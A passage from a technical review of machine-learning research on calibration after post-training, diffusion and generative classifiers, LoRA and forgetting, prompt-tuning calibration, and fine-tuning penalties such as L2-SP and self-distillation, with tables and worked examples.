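Suppose the content-free prompt yields 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", and an input scores 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the input's scores by the content-free ones gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61. The method has raised the threshold for "yes" from 0.5 to 0.7, so the prediction changes from "yes" to "no". This is equivalent to adding a constant to each class's logit, much as Mai and colleagues did for classes missing from the fine-tuning data.

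Zhao and colleagues averaged each label's score over three content-free inputs, then divided the label's score on real inputs by that average. This raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 points. The method assumes that every label should score equally on a content-free input. If 70% of the real inputs are "yes", a starting score of 0.7 for "yes" may be sensible, and dividing by it discards useful information. Although the method is called contextual calibration, it doesn't aim to match confidence to accuracy.

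### Post-training and the chat format

GPT-2 and GPT-3 were base models, but most people now use post-trained models, which have a different problem. In the comparison of six open models on MMLU by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, described earlier, post-training (which they call instruction tuning) raised accuracy by 3.7 points but worsened calibration, increasing ECE by 13.1 points.

To test whether the chat format was responsible, the researchers scored each post-trained model twice, once with a plain-text prompt, as for a base model, and once in the chat format, where markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Post-trained models often begin a reply with a word like "Sure", so the researchers started the assistant's turn with "Answer:" and read the probability that each of the four answer letters would come next. The table gives the results for two of the models.

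| Model | Version and prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 62.8% | 0.066 |
| | Post-trained, plain text | 68.8% | 0.118 |
| | Post-trained, chat format | 69.1% | 0.167 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Base | 49.5% | 0.062 |
| | Post-trained, plain text | 57.0% | 0.384 |
| | Post-trained, chat format | 58.1% | 0.421 |

The chat format raised accuracy by 1.1 points and ECE by 0.027 on average across the six models. Post-training itself therefore accounts for most of the miscalibration, although the chat format contributed almost as much for Llama 3.1 8B.

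Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 42% of the questions in the chat format and had an ECE of 0.42, as a model would if it gave nearly every answer it chose a probability close to 1. This interpretation assumes that the ECE counts only the chosen answer. The paper describes its measure as covering all four options, but at this accuracy, a Brier score averaged over four options could not reach the reported 0.416.

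Contextual calibration would not correct this kind of error. A model that gives 0.99 to whichever letter it picks can still give all four letters equal probability when the question is empty, and dividing by equal probabilities and renormalizing leaves the 0.99 unchanged.

### Asking for a stated confidence

Post-training also worsens the calibration of stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the four options of a question one at a time and recorded its confidence in each, using P(True), a percentage and a seven-step verbal scale. In the chat format, all six post-trained models had a higher ECE than their base versions with all three methods. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE rose from 0.191 to 0.233 with P(True) and from 0.348 to 0.513 with percentages.

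These numbers are not comparable with those from option scoring, although they look much worse. Three of every four answers in the second test are wrong by design, so a model that reports 90% for every answer has an ECE of 0.65. Option scoring also forces the probabilities of the four letters to sum to 100%, but asking about each answer separately does not. When the answers appeared as the assistant's own, the four probabilities summed to about 198% to 315% on average, depending on the method.

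Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *BaseCal*. They tested three post-trained models of seven or eight billion parameters on five sets of questions, comparing each model's stated confidence with the average probability of the tokens in its answer. Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, but its ECE was never below 0.15. On web search questions from Natural Questions, for example, Olmo2's ECE was 0.203 with stated confidence and 0.440 with token probabilities. P(True) had a lower ECE than token probabilities in only seven of the 15 combinations. Asking a post-trained model for its confidence therefore often gives better calibration than using its token probabilities, but the stated number is still a poor guide to how often the model is right.

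### Higher confidence in answers presented as the model's own

Language models assign higher confidence to the same answer when it appears in the assistant's turn than when it appears in the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed one of a question's answer options in one turn or the other, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Putting the option in the assistant's turn raised confidence by an average of 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with verbal ratings.

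The researchers placed every option in the assistant's turn, including the wrong ones, so the model had not chosen most of these answers. The effect apparently came from the answer's position in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats text in its own turn as something it would have written only if the answer were likely to be right. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers.

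Users can apply this finding without retraining the model. After the model answers, they start a new conversation, put the answer in the user message, and ask how confident the model is in it. This lowered the average ECE by 0.098 with P(True), 0.179 with percentages and 0.261 with verbal ratings. The reduction varied greatly between models. With P(True), it was 0.252 for Gemma 3 4B but only 0.002 for Qwen3 4B. A test on GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, gave reductions of 0.077 to 0.113.

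Part of the gain comes from the design of the test. When three-quarters of the answers are wrong, anything that lowers confidence in all of them lowers the ECE. The design cannot explain all of the gain, because the pattern held on three other tests where the models wrote their own answers, with average reductions between 0.063 and 0.181. But confidence changed by a similar amount for right and wrong answers, so the lower ECE may not help much in deciding which answers to reject. For the percentage method, the wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so the turn may not explain the whole difference.

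### Why post-training raises confidence

One of several proposed causes is the reward model, a network that learns from people's preferences to score a chat model's answers during reinforcement learning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not the answers are correct. Training on such scores would teach a model to sound sure. The finding is direct evidence of a bias in the reward, and it fits well with models overstating their confidence. It's less clear why rewarding confident wording would raise the probability a model assigns to one answer letter on a multiple-choice exam question.

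Preference collapse, which Xiao and colleagues (2025) proposed, could raise answer probabilities even if the reward were accurate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best solution is

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto \pi_0(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta}.$$

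Suppose that the starting model gives two answers equal probability and that 57% of people prefer the first. In the standard model of preferences, this corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds for the first answer become $e^3 \approx 20$, so training raises its probability from 50% to about 95% without any new evidence about which answer is true.

A third proposal, which Tan and colleagues attribute to Wang and colleagues (2025), is that the fine-tuning data overlaps with the pre-training data. If the model already answers the training examples correctly, fine-tuning on them would mainly inflate its logits, as described in the previous section.

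Tan and colleagues tested versions of Olmo2 that its developers released after different stages of post-training, and found that each was worse calibrated than the base model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Zhu and colleagues (2023) had earlier linked overconfidence to instruction tuning and synthetic training data. If fine-tuning on example answers is enough to cause overconfidence, reward models and preference collapse cannot be its only causes. But each later version of Olmo2 starts from the one before it and may inherit its overconfidence, so this comparison does not show how much each stage adds. Because base models are well calibrated, some methods use them to correct the tuned models.

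### Classifying images by denoising

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. During training, it receives an image with noise added, together with a caption, and predicts the noise. To classify an image $x$, one makes $N$ noisy copies of it, $x_i = \sqrt{a_i}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_i}\,n_i$, where $n_i$ is random noise and $a_i$ sets the noise level (the smaller it is, the less of the image remains). One then measures how well the network predicts the noise in each copy under each class label $y$:

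$$E_y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl\|\hat n(x_i, y) - n_i\bigr\|^2.$$

Here $\hat n(x_i, y)$ is the network's prediction. A low error means that the label helps to explain the image. If all classes are equally common, the diffusion classifier sets

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E_y}}{\sum_k e^{-E_k}}.$$

The error varies much more between noise samples than between labels. Li and colleagues therefore used the same noise samples and noise levels for every label, so that most of this variation cancels when the labels are compared.

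The diffusion classifier classified 61.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly without any training on labelled examples. A small version of CLIP scored 58.2% and a much larger one, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, scored 76.8%, although the three models had different training data. A classifier trained on Stable Diffusion's hidden features did worse than the diffusion classifier on six of eight datasets, including ImageNet (56.6%), even though it was trained on labelled examples. That trained classifier used features from only one layer at one noise level, so other features might have done better.

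The main drawback is speed, because the network has to process the image many times for every class, whereas CLIP processes it only once. Even after dropping unlikely classes early, Li and colleagues needed about 18 seconds to classify one image of a pet and about 1,000 seconds to classify one from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

The probabilities may also be unreliable because $E_y$ only approximates the negative log-likelihood, omitting weights and terms from the exact bound. Suppose the errors for two labels are 10.0 and 10.4. The formula gives the first label a probability of 0.60. If the correct scale were ten times as large, the probability would be 0.98, with the same predicted label. A small but consistent modelling error can also make generative text classifiers extremely confident. A difference of 0.02 per token in log probability between two labels adds up to 10 over 500 tokens,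 which makes the odds about 22,000 to 1.

### Do generative classifiers rely less on spurious features?

A discriminative classifier can stop learning once it finds any cue that predicts the label, while a generative classifier has to model the whole input. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested whether this makes generative classifiers more robust. They trained both kinds from scratch on five datasets and tuned them using only in-distribution data. The generative classifiers were diffusion models for images and a small language model for text.

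Waterbirds contains images of land birds and water birds, usually against matching backgrounds. CelebA is the hair-colour task, Camelyon is the tumour task, FMoW is a set of satellite images, and CivilComments is a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not. In the table, "shifted" means a new hospital for Camelyon, the region with the lowest accuracy in images from a later period for FMoW, and the group with the lowest accuracy for the other datasets. The "best discriminative" column includes methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious features without using labels for those features.

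| Dataset | ID: standard | ID: generative | Shifted: standard | Shifted: best discriminative | Shifted: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

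The generative classifier had the highest accuracy under distribution shift on all five datasets, but its lead varied greatly. On CelebA, a discriminative model trained on class-balanced data did almost as well. On CivilComments, the generative classifier beat the best alternative by three points under shift, but its in-distribution accuracy was about 11 points lower than the standard classifier's.

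The researchers' explanation is that a discriminative model quickly fits most examples using the spurious cue, after which the gradients from those examples almost vanish and the model learns little more from them. On CivilComments, the discriminative model's gradients did shrink in this way, while the generative model's stayed large. A language model given the label first, so that it learned $p(x \mid y)$, scored 61.4% on the worst group. One that learned to predict both the comment and the label after it scored 35.4%, no better than one that learned only the label (35.7%), so learning to model text does not by itself explain the benefit. But the standard classifier in the table, which has a different architecture, reached 53.3%, so the 26-point gap between the label-first and label-only models exaggerates the advantage over discriminative models in general.

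The advantage also depends on how reliable the real signal is. The researchers studied this with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier that fits a Gaussian to each class. If the features are independent within each class, the classifier weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its within-class variance.

If the labels are +1 and −1, a real feature whose mean equals the label and whose standard deviation is 0.15 gets a weight of 2/0.0225 = 89. A spurious feature that equals the label in 90% of cases and has the opposite sign otherwise has class means of ±0.8 and a variance of 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36 = 4.4 and it has almost no influence on the classifier's predictions. If the standard deviation of the real feature rises to 0.6, its weight falls to 5.6, and the spurious feature has nearly as much influence. Accuracy then falls from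 almost 100% to about 63% on cases where the spurious feature is misleading. In the researchers' simulations, which also included many noise features, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both ID and OOD data when the real feature's standard deviation was 0.6.

These experiments provide little evidence about adapting a pre-trained model, because the classifiers were trained from scratch. The one partial exception was a pre-trained network that compressed the images before the diffusion model processed them. Replacing it with a simple method fitted to each dataset lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%, but raised accuracy at the new hospital from 90.8% to 93.8%. In a separate comparison on CelebA, the discriminative classifier did better when it was fine-tuned from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, but it still had less effective robustness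 than the generative classifier.

For text, whether a generative or a discriminative classifier does better also depends on the size of the model and the amount of data. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained both kinds from scratch on nine datasets. The generative classifiers did better with 12-layer networks and few examples. With a single layer, all methods were close to guessing when data were scarce, and only the discriminative classifier kept improving as the data increased. A generative language model also has to process the text once for each label, which takes a lot of computation when there are many labels.

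### Objections from zero-shot diffusion classifiers

A pre-trained image generator used as a classifier can depend more than CLIP does on irrelevant parts of an image. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2 with the OpenCLIP model that shares its text encoder, using photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. The diffusion classifier's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 76.8% when the background's colour was changed, and to 72.4% when its texture was changed. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 92.0% and 90.1%, respectively.

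Large objects caused similar errors. In one test, each image showed several objects, and the classifier chose between a correct caption and one with a single object changed. When the changed object was the largest and came first in the caption, the diffusion classifier was right 95% of the time and OpenCLIP almost 100%. When the changed object was smaller and the largest came last, accuracy fell to 59% for the diffusion classifier and 77% for OpenCLIP. The denoising error is a sum over the whole image, so a large area can outweigh a small one that contains the relevant object.

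This is consistent with the results on Waterbirds. The background affects the decision only if the model predicts the background better under one label than another. A model trained on the task's own labels can learn from exceptions that water birds can appear on land. Stable Diffusion learned from web captions, in which objects and backgrounds are correlated, and the zero-shot method does not correct for this.

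The diffusion classifier was better than OpenCLIP at matching properties to objects. For example, given a picture of a strawberry and a banana, a classifier should choose "a red strawberry" over "a yellow strawberry". In such tests, the diffusion classifier chose the other object's property less often than OpenCLIP in all seven categories, but it chose the correct property more often in only five.

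A diffusion classifier's success also depends on the style of the images. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on 33 tasks. The models often did better than CLIP at spatial relations but did poorly at counting. Each version was good at classifying its own generated images and worse on images from the other versions. The newest, Stable Diffusion 3-m, was the best generator but averaged 39% on the benchmark tasks, compared with 43% for the earlier ones. Using 5% of the target data to choose how much weight each noise level gets made up much of the shortfall, but the classifier is then no longer zero-shot.

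## Does training fewer parameters protect the model?

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. One such method, LoRA, often causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, partly because the model often learns less of the new task. In some recent comparisons, full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate led to better performance on the new task and less forgetting than LoRA. Training very few parameters can also leave a model badly miscalibrated, as happens with some kinds of prompt tuning.

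### What each method can change

LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, by

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor that the user chooses. (Many descriptions leave out the factor and write $W + BA$.) Training usually starts with $B = 0$, so the model is unchanged at first. The number of trained values is $r(m+n)$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of $r = 8$, that is 65,536 values, compared with 16.8 million in $W$, or about 0.4%.

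The rank $r$ limits how many directions the update can act on. $A$ reduces the layer's input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those numbers into a change in the output. If all $r$ numbers are zero for some input, the layer's output for that input stays the same.

Bias-only tuning is more restrictive because it trains only $b$ in a layer that computes $Wx + b$. Changing $b$ shifts the layer's output by the same amount for every input. This can change which units are active in later layers, but it cannot make the layer respond to a feature of its input that $W$ ignores.

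Adapters are small networks inserted between the existing layers. Each one typically compresses the features to a few numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result to the original size, and adds it to the features. The change therefore depends on the input, as with LoRA. But because the change is nonlinear, it cannot be merged into $W$, so the adapted model runs slightly slower.

Prompt tuning changes none of the model's weights. In a language model, it trains vectors that are added to the input, and these affect the answer only through how the frozen layers process them. In CLIP, the simplest version places the trained vectors before each class name. This changes the text vectors that CLIP compares with an image, but not the image's features.

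One can also train all the weights in a few selected layers. Those weights can change in any way, but if only the last layers are trained, they cannot recover information that earlier layers have discarded. Linear probing is the extreme case, because it trains only a final linear layer.

### Savings in memory and storage

The most common optimisers keep a gradient and two running averages for every trained weight. At four bytes per number, fully fine-tuning a model with seven billion weights needs 84 GB for these alone. Training 0.4% as many values needs about 0.3 GB. Total memory falls by a smaller factor, because the frozen weights and the intermediate results of each layer still take up memory.

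At two bytes per value, each fully fine-tuned copy of the model takes 14 GB of storage, while each set of LoRA matrices takes 56 MB. If the matrices are kept separate, removing them restores the original model exactly. This protects the original model, but it does not make predictions more reliable while the matrices are in use.

Training fewer parameters sometimes causes no loss of accuracy. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for detecting unsafe prompts, cites Hu and colleagues, who used LoRA to match or exceed full fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with 10,000 times fewer trained parameters. It also cites a test on more than 100 tasks with the much smaller T5-base, where LoRA scored about two points lower on average than full fine-tuning.

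### What LoRA learns and what it forgets

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, the best-known comparison of forgetting, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They searched for the best learning rate for each method. The training was either continued pre-training on up to 20 billion tokens or instruction fine-tuning on questions with answers. They measured learning with programming or school mathematics problems, and forgetting with the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

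| Training | New task: LoRA | New task: full | General tests: LoRA | General tests: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pre-training | 22.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| Mathematics, continued pre-training | 20.3% | 29.3% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| Code, instructions | 49.8% | 49.7% | 50.9% | 41.4% |
| Mathematics, instructions | 63.4% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 55.9% |

The LoRA figures are for rank 256, except the general score after training on code instructions, which is for rank 64. The scores on the new task are each method's best, and the general scores may come from a different point in training.

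LoRA preserved much more of the general score after training on code, but made almost no difference after training on mathematics. It learned less at lower ranks, scoring 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64 after four epochs of code instructions.

LoRA may forget less than full fine-tuning partly because it learns less. In continued pre-training on code, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same score that full fine-tuning reached after 4 billion. Biderman and colleagues therefore also compared how much the models had forgotten at similar scores on the new task. LoRA still forgot less when trained on code, but when trained on mathematics, the two methods forgot about the same amount or full fine-tuning forgot less.

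LoRA alone does not prevent forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a model trained with LoRA but no extra regularisation had lost about 5.5 points on its earlier abilities by the time its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark peaked.

### Comparisons at equal accuracy and across learning rates

Comparing models that do equally well on the new task separates the effect of training fewer parameters from the effect of learning less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with RoBERTa on six classification tasks. LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning, as measured by the loss on a sample of pre-training text, so underfitting was not the whole explanation.

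However, LoRA's advantage depended on the settings. When the researchers fixed $\alpha$ at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank, LoRA reached the same accuracy on the new tasks but forgot more. At high learning rates, it forgot more than full fine-tuning.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, varied the learning rate for both LoRA and full fine-tuning and measured learning and forgetting at several points in each run. With GPT-2, when both methods used the same optimiser as pre-training, they could find for every LoRA model a fully fine-tuned model that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. A test on Llama-2-7B also favoured full fine-tuning. When they kept only the learning rate that was best for the new task, they reproduced the 2024 result, so the two findings are compatible.

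Liu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B only on mathematics, where the 2024 study had found a slight advantage for full fine-tuning. Their GPT-2 experiments included code, but they did not repeat the larger-scale code comparison in which LoRA had done best.

A lower learning rate can greatly reduce forgetting without any restriction on rank. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools with ordinary SFT. A lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points compared with the best settings for that task, but preserved 9.27 points more on a set of earlier abilities. They did not test LoRA, but the result shows how much choosing settings by the new task alone can affect a comparison between methods.

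Even parameter-efficient methods that train similar numbers of parameters can differ in how much the model forgets. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared LoRA with five alternatives on mathematics, code and image generation. They gave the methods roughly equal numbers of trained parameters, tuned each learning rate separately, and generally repeated training with three random seeds. The methods often scored similarly on the new tasks but differed in forgetting, which LoRA limited most consistently. PiSSA, which starts its low-rank matrices from the strongest directions of $W$ instead of a zero update, often caused more forgetting.

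Such controls are rare. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on parameter-efficient methods, and only seven clearly documented the use of validation data to choose among at least three learning rates for each method.

Results also conflict when a model learns several tasks in a row. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT lost an average of 19.9 points on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and only 0.6 with LoRA. But its final average accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA. BERT must have learned much more with full fine-tuning to finish ahead despite the larger loss.

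Shuttleworth and colleagues found the opposite when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence. Models trained with LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than fully fine-tuned models did, at every rank they tried. They merged each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next, so the changes accumulated. Keeping a separate update for each task would avoid this, provided the user knows which task an input belongs to.

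### Why a low-rank update can do a lot of damage

The rank of an update says nothing about its size. Suppose full fine-tuning changes each of the 16.8 million weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by 0.0001. The square root of the sum of the squared changes is 0.41, so for an input of length 1, the output changes by at most 0.41. Now consider the rank-one update

$$\Delta W = 10\,u v^\top,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1. LoRA can produce this update with only 8,192 trained values, but for the input $v$, the output changes by 10. Inputs perpendicular to $v$ are unaffected. How much the model forgets therefore depends on whether inputs from its earlier tasks have a large component along $v$.

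Liu and colleagues use an approximation that makes the same point for the whole model. If pre-training ended near a minimum of its loss and fine-tuning changes the weights $\theta_0$ by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the pre-training loss rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Doubling the update quadruples the forgetting, and an update in a sharply curved direction does more harm than an equally large one in a flat direction. The number of trained parameters does not appear in the formula.

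LoRA's settings can make its updates large. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rates were about ten times those for full fine-tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) points out that scaling by $\alpha/r$ also makes the update's size depend mainly on $\alpha$ rather than on the rank.

Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for such large changes in real models. They compared the singular vectors of each matrix before and after fine-tuning, and searched for strong new vectors that resembled none of the original ones. They called these intruder dimensions. LoRA produced many of them, while full fine-tuning produced almost none. When they weakened the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix of a Llama model trained on mathematics, forgetting fell by a third and accuracy on the new task fell by only 0.1%.

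Weakening any part of an update also moves the model back towards its original weights, which could in itself reduce forgetting. Li and colleagues provide evidence that it matters which part is weakened too. They restored either the strongest, the intermediate or the weakest original directions to their state before fine-tuning. Restoring the strongest reduced forgetting most for all six methods, even in some cases where it changed the weights less than restoring the others did.

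### Accuracy under distribution shift

Forgetting tests measure old abilities, so they do not show how well a model handles new versions of the task it has just learned. Training fewer parameters does not reliably improve that either. Linear probing, which trains only a new head, was more accurate than full fine-tuning on most of the ten shifts that Kumar and colleagues tested, but training only a new head on a few labelled images halved CLIP's accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet.

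### Calibration after prompt tuning

Prompt tuning can harm calibration even though it changes none of the model's weights. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) and *M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) measured this with CLIP. Both studies split each dataset's classes into two groups, tuned the prompt on a few labelled images per class from one group, and tested it on both groups. Each also proposed extra loss terms to improve calibration.

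The table gives results from Ahamed and colleagues, averaged over ten datasets. CoOp is an early form of prompt tuning that trains only vectors placed before the class name.

| Method | Trained classes: accuracy | Trained classes: ECE | New classes: accuracy | New classes: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.2% | 0.038 | 74.9% | 0.047 |
| CoOp | 81.5% | 0.068 | 69.3% | 0.126 |
| CoOp with M-PFT | 83.0% | 0.029 | 72.7% | 0.048 |
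| Nine prompt-tuning methods | 82.0% | 0.045 | 74.1% | 0.060 |
| The nine with Sharifdeen's terms | 82.4% | 0.037 | 74.1% | 0.042 |
| The nine with M-PFT | 82.5% | 0.039 | 75.3% | 0.039 |

CoOp made CLIP much more accurate on the classes it was tuned on, but less accurate on new ones, where its ECE nearly tripled. A prompt of 16 vectors with 512 numbers each has only 8,192 trained values, so training few parameters did not protect the model here. But MMRL, another of the nine methods, had a lower ECE than zero-shot CLIP on both groups of classes.

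Prompt-tuned models tend to be underconfident on trained classes and overconfident on new ones. Ahamed and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to tuning that moves the text vectors of different classes closer together. If the angle between two classes' vectors is $\theta$, the log odds between those classes cannot exceed $2\tau\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\tau$ is the factor by which CLIP multiplies its similarity scores. But with CLIP's usual factor of 100, even an angle of 10 degrees allows log odds of 17, or a confidence of almost 1. The limit alone therefore cannot explain the underconfidence unless the vectors nearly coincide.

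The tuned vectors also precede the names of new classes, which moves the text vectors of those classes away from their pre-trained positions. There are no training images of the new classes to correct this.

Confidence needs to rise on trained classes and fall on new ones, so a single temperature cannot correct both. In tests by Sharifdeen and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced CoOp's ECE on trained classes from 0.064 to 0.030, about as well as their own method (0.029). On new classes, it reduced ECE only from 0.125 to 0.095, while their method reduced it to 0.048. More than half of their method's improvement on trained classes came from one of the 11 datasets, a set of aircraft photographs.

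Their method adds two terms to the cross-entropy loss. If $m_i$ is the logit of the correct class for image $i$ minus the highest other logit, the margin term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -a\,\mathrm{mean}(m_i) + b\,\mathrm{Var}(m_i),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. It rewards a large average margin, which raises confidence on trained classes, and penalises margins that vary widely between images. A moment-matching term keeps the average and the covariance of the text vectors close to those of the original CLIP. Individual vectors can still move, as long as the set as a whole keeps its centre and spread.

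M-PFT works on the angles between text vectors instead. Its separation term is the average, over all classes, of the cosine similarity between a class's vector and the most similar other one, so minimising it pushes the closest classes apart. Its anchoring term is the average squared angle between each tuned vector and its original position. Ahamed and colleagues tested the two terms separately with MaPLe, a method that also trains prompt vectors for the image side of CLIP:

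| Loss | Trained classes: ECE | New classes: accuracy | New classes: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.033 | 75.6% | 0.062 |
| With separation | 0.025 | 72.1% | 0.068 |
| With anchoring | 0.033 | 75.4% | 0.043 |
| With both | 0.028 | 76.1% | 0.041 |

Separation improved calibration on trained classes but worsened both accuracy and calibration on new ones. Anchoring accounted for nearly all the improvement in calibration on new classes.

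The other study's results agree if we correct an apparent error in one reported average. Sharifdeen and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.051 on new classes with the margin term alone, but their figures for the ten individual datasets average about 0.062, no better than without the term. Adding moment matching reduced the average to 0.045. The two studies are not independent, because they share an author and most of their datasets, but in both, calibration on new classes improved mainly when the loss kept the text vectors close to their pre-trained arrangement.

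## Does staying close to the pre-trained model preserve its robustness?

Keeping a model close to its pre-trained state during fine-tuning preserves part of its robustness. Some methods do this with a penalty during training, while others fine-tune as usual and then average the new weights with the pre-trained ones. In tests with CLIP on ImageNet, the best methods beat both the original model and ordinary fine-tuning on shifted data. Simple averaging raised accuracy on shifted data almost as much as a far more elaborate penalty did, but the penalty gave better calibration. All these methods work only if the pre-trained model is already reasonably good at the task.

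### Penalties on weights and on outputs

L2-SP penalises the distance between the current weights $W$ and the pre-trained weights $W_0$ by adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W - W_0\|^2$ to the training loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Self-distillation penalises distance in the outputs instead. It keeps a copy of the model, called the teacher, and penalises the model being trained, called the student, when the two models' outputs differ on the training examples. In the simplest version, the teacher is the pre-trained model and never changes.

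Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, worked out where each method ends up in a simplified version of CLIP. The image encoder is a single matrix $W$, the text encoder stays frozen, and a squared error replaces CLIP's usual loss. The columns of $X$ are the training images, and the columns of $Y$ are the outputs that the frozen text encoder asks for. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that occur in the training images, and let $W_\star = YX^\top(XX^\top)^+$ be the smallest matrix that fits the task as well as possible (the $+$ denotes a pseudoinverse). Gradient descent from $W_0$ then converges to

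$$W_{\text{FT}} = W_0(I-P) + W_\star$$

without a penalty, to

$$W_{\text{SD}} = W_0(I-P) + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}W_0P + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}W_\star$$

with self-distillation, and to

$$W_{L_2} = (YX^\top + \lambda W_0)(XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

with L2-SP.

Suppose the pre-trained weights are $(1, 1)$, the only training input is $(3, 0)$, its target is 6, and $\lambda = 1$. The pre-trained model outputs 3 for this input. Fine-tuning without a penalty gives the weights $(2, 1)$, which fit the target exactly. Self-distillation gives $(1.5, 1)$, halfway between those weights and the pre-trained ones. L2-SP gives $(1.9, 1)$, because the first weight is $(6 \times 3 + 1)/(9 + 1)$.

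The second weight stays at 1 in all three cases. This contradicts *TRACER*'s description of L2-SP as blending old and new weights in every direction, including those that the training data never cover. The paper's own formula also contradicts that description. If $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $(XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}u = u/\lambda$, so $W_{L_2}u = W_0u$. The paper's appendix derives the same result.

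The penalties differ in directions that the training data cover. Self-distillation moves the weights a fraction $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the way to the new solution in every such direction. L2-SP moves them a fraction $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$, where $\mu$ measures how large the training inputs are in that direction. If the training input were $(0.3, 0)$ with a target of 0.6, self-distillation would still move the first weight from 1 to 1.5, but L2-SP would move it only to 1.08. L2-SP therefore mainly protects directions in which the training inputs are small.

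As in the logistic regression described earlier, the weights in unfamiliar directions don't change even without a penalty, and there is no feature distortion because there is no separate head to train. So a penalty can help on new data only if the old weights were better in the familiar directions. Suppose the first coordinate records a chest drain, which predicts disease more strongly at the training hospital than elsewhere. A weight of 1.5 would be too low at the training hospital but could work better than 2 at other hospitals.

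### How well the simple penalties work

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues first tested the penalties on a small nonlinear network that had learned to match handwritten digits with captions. They fine-tuned it on coloured digits, where red nearly always meant a digit from 0 to 4 and blue a digit from 5 to 9. Without a penalty, accuracy on the original digits fell from 96.8% to 59.0%. It fell by 13.6 points with L2-SP and by 1.8 points with self-distillation from a fixed teacher.

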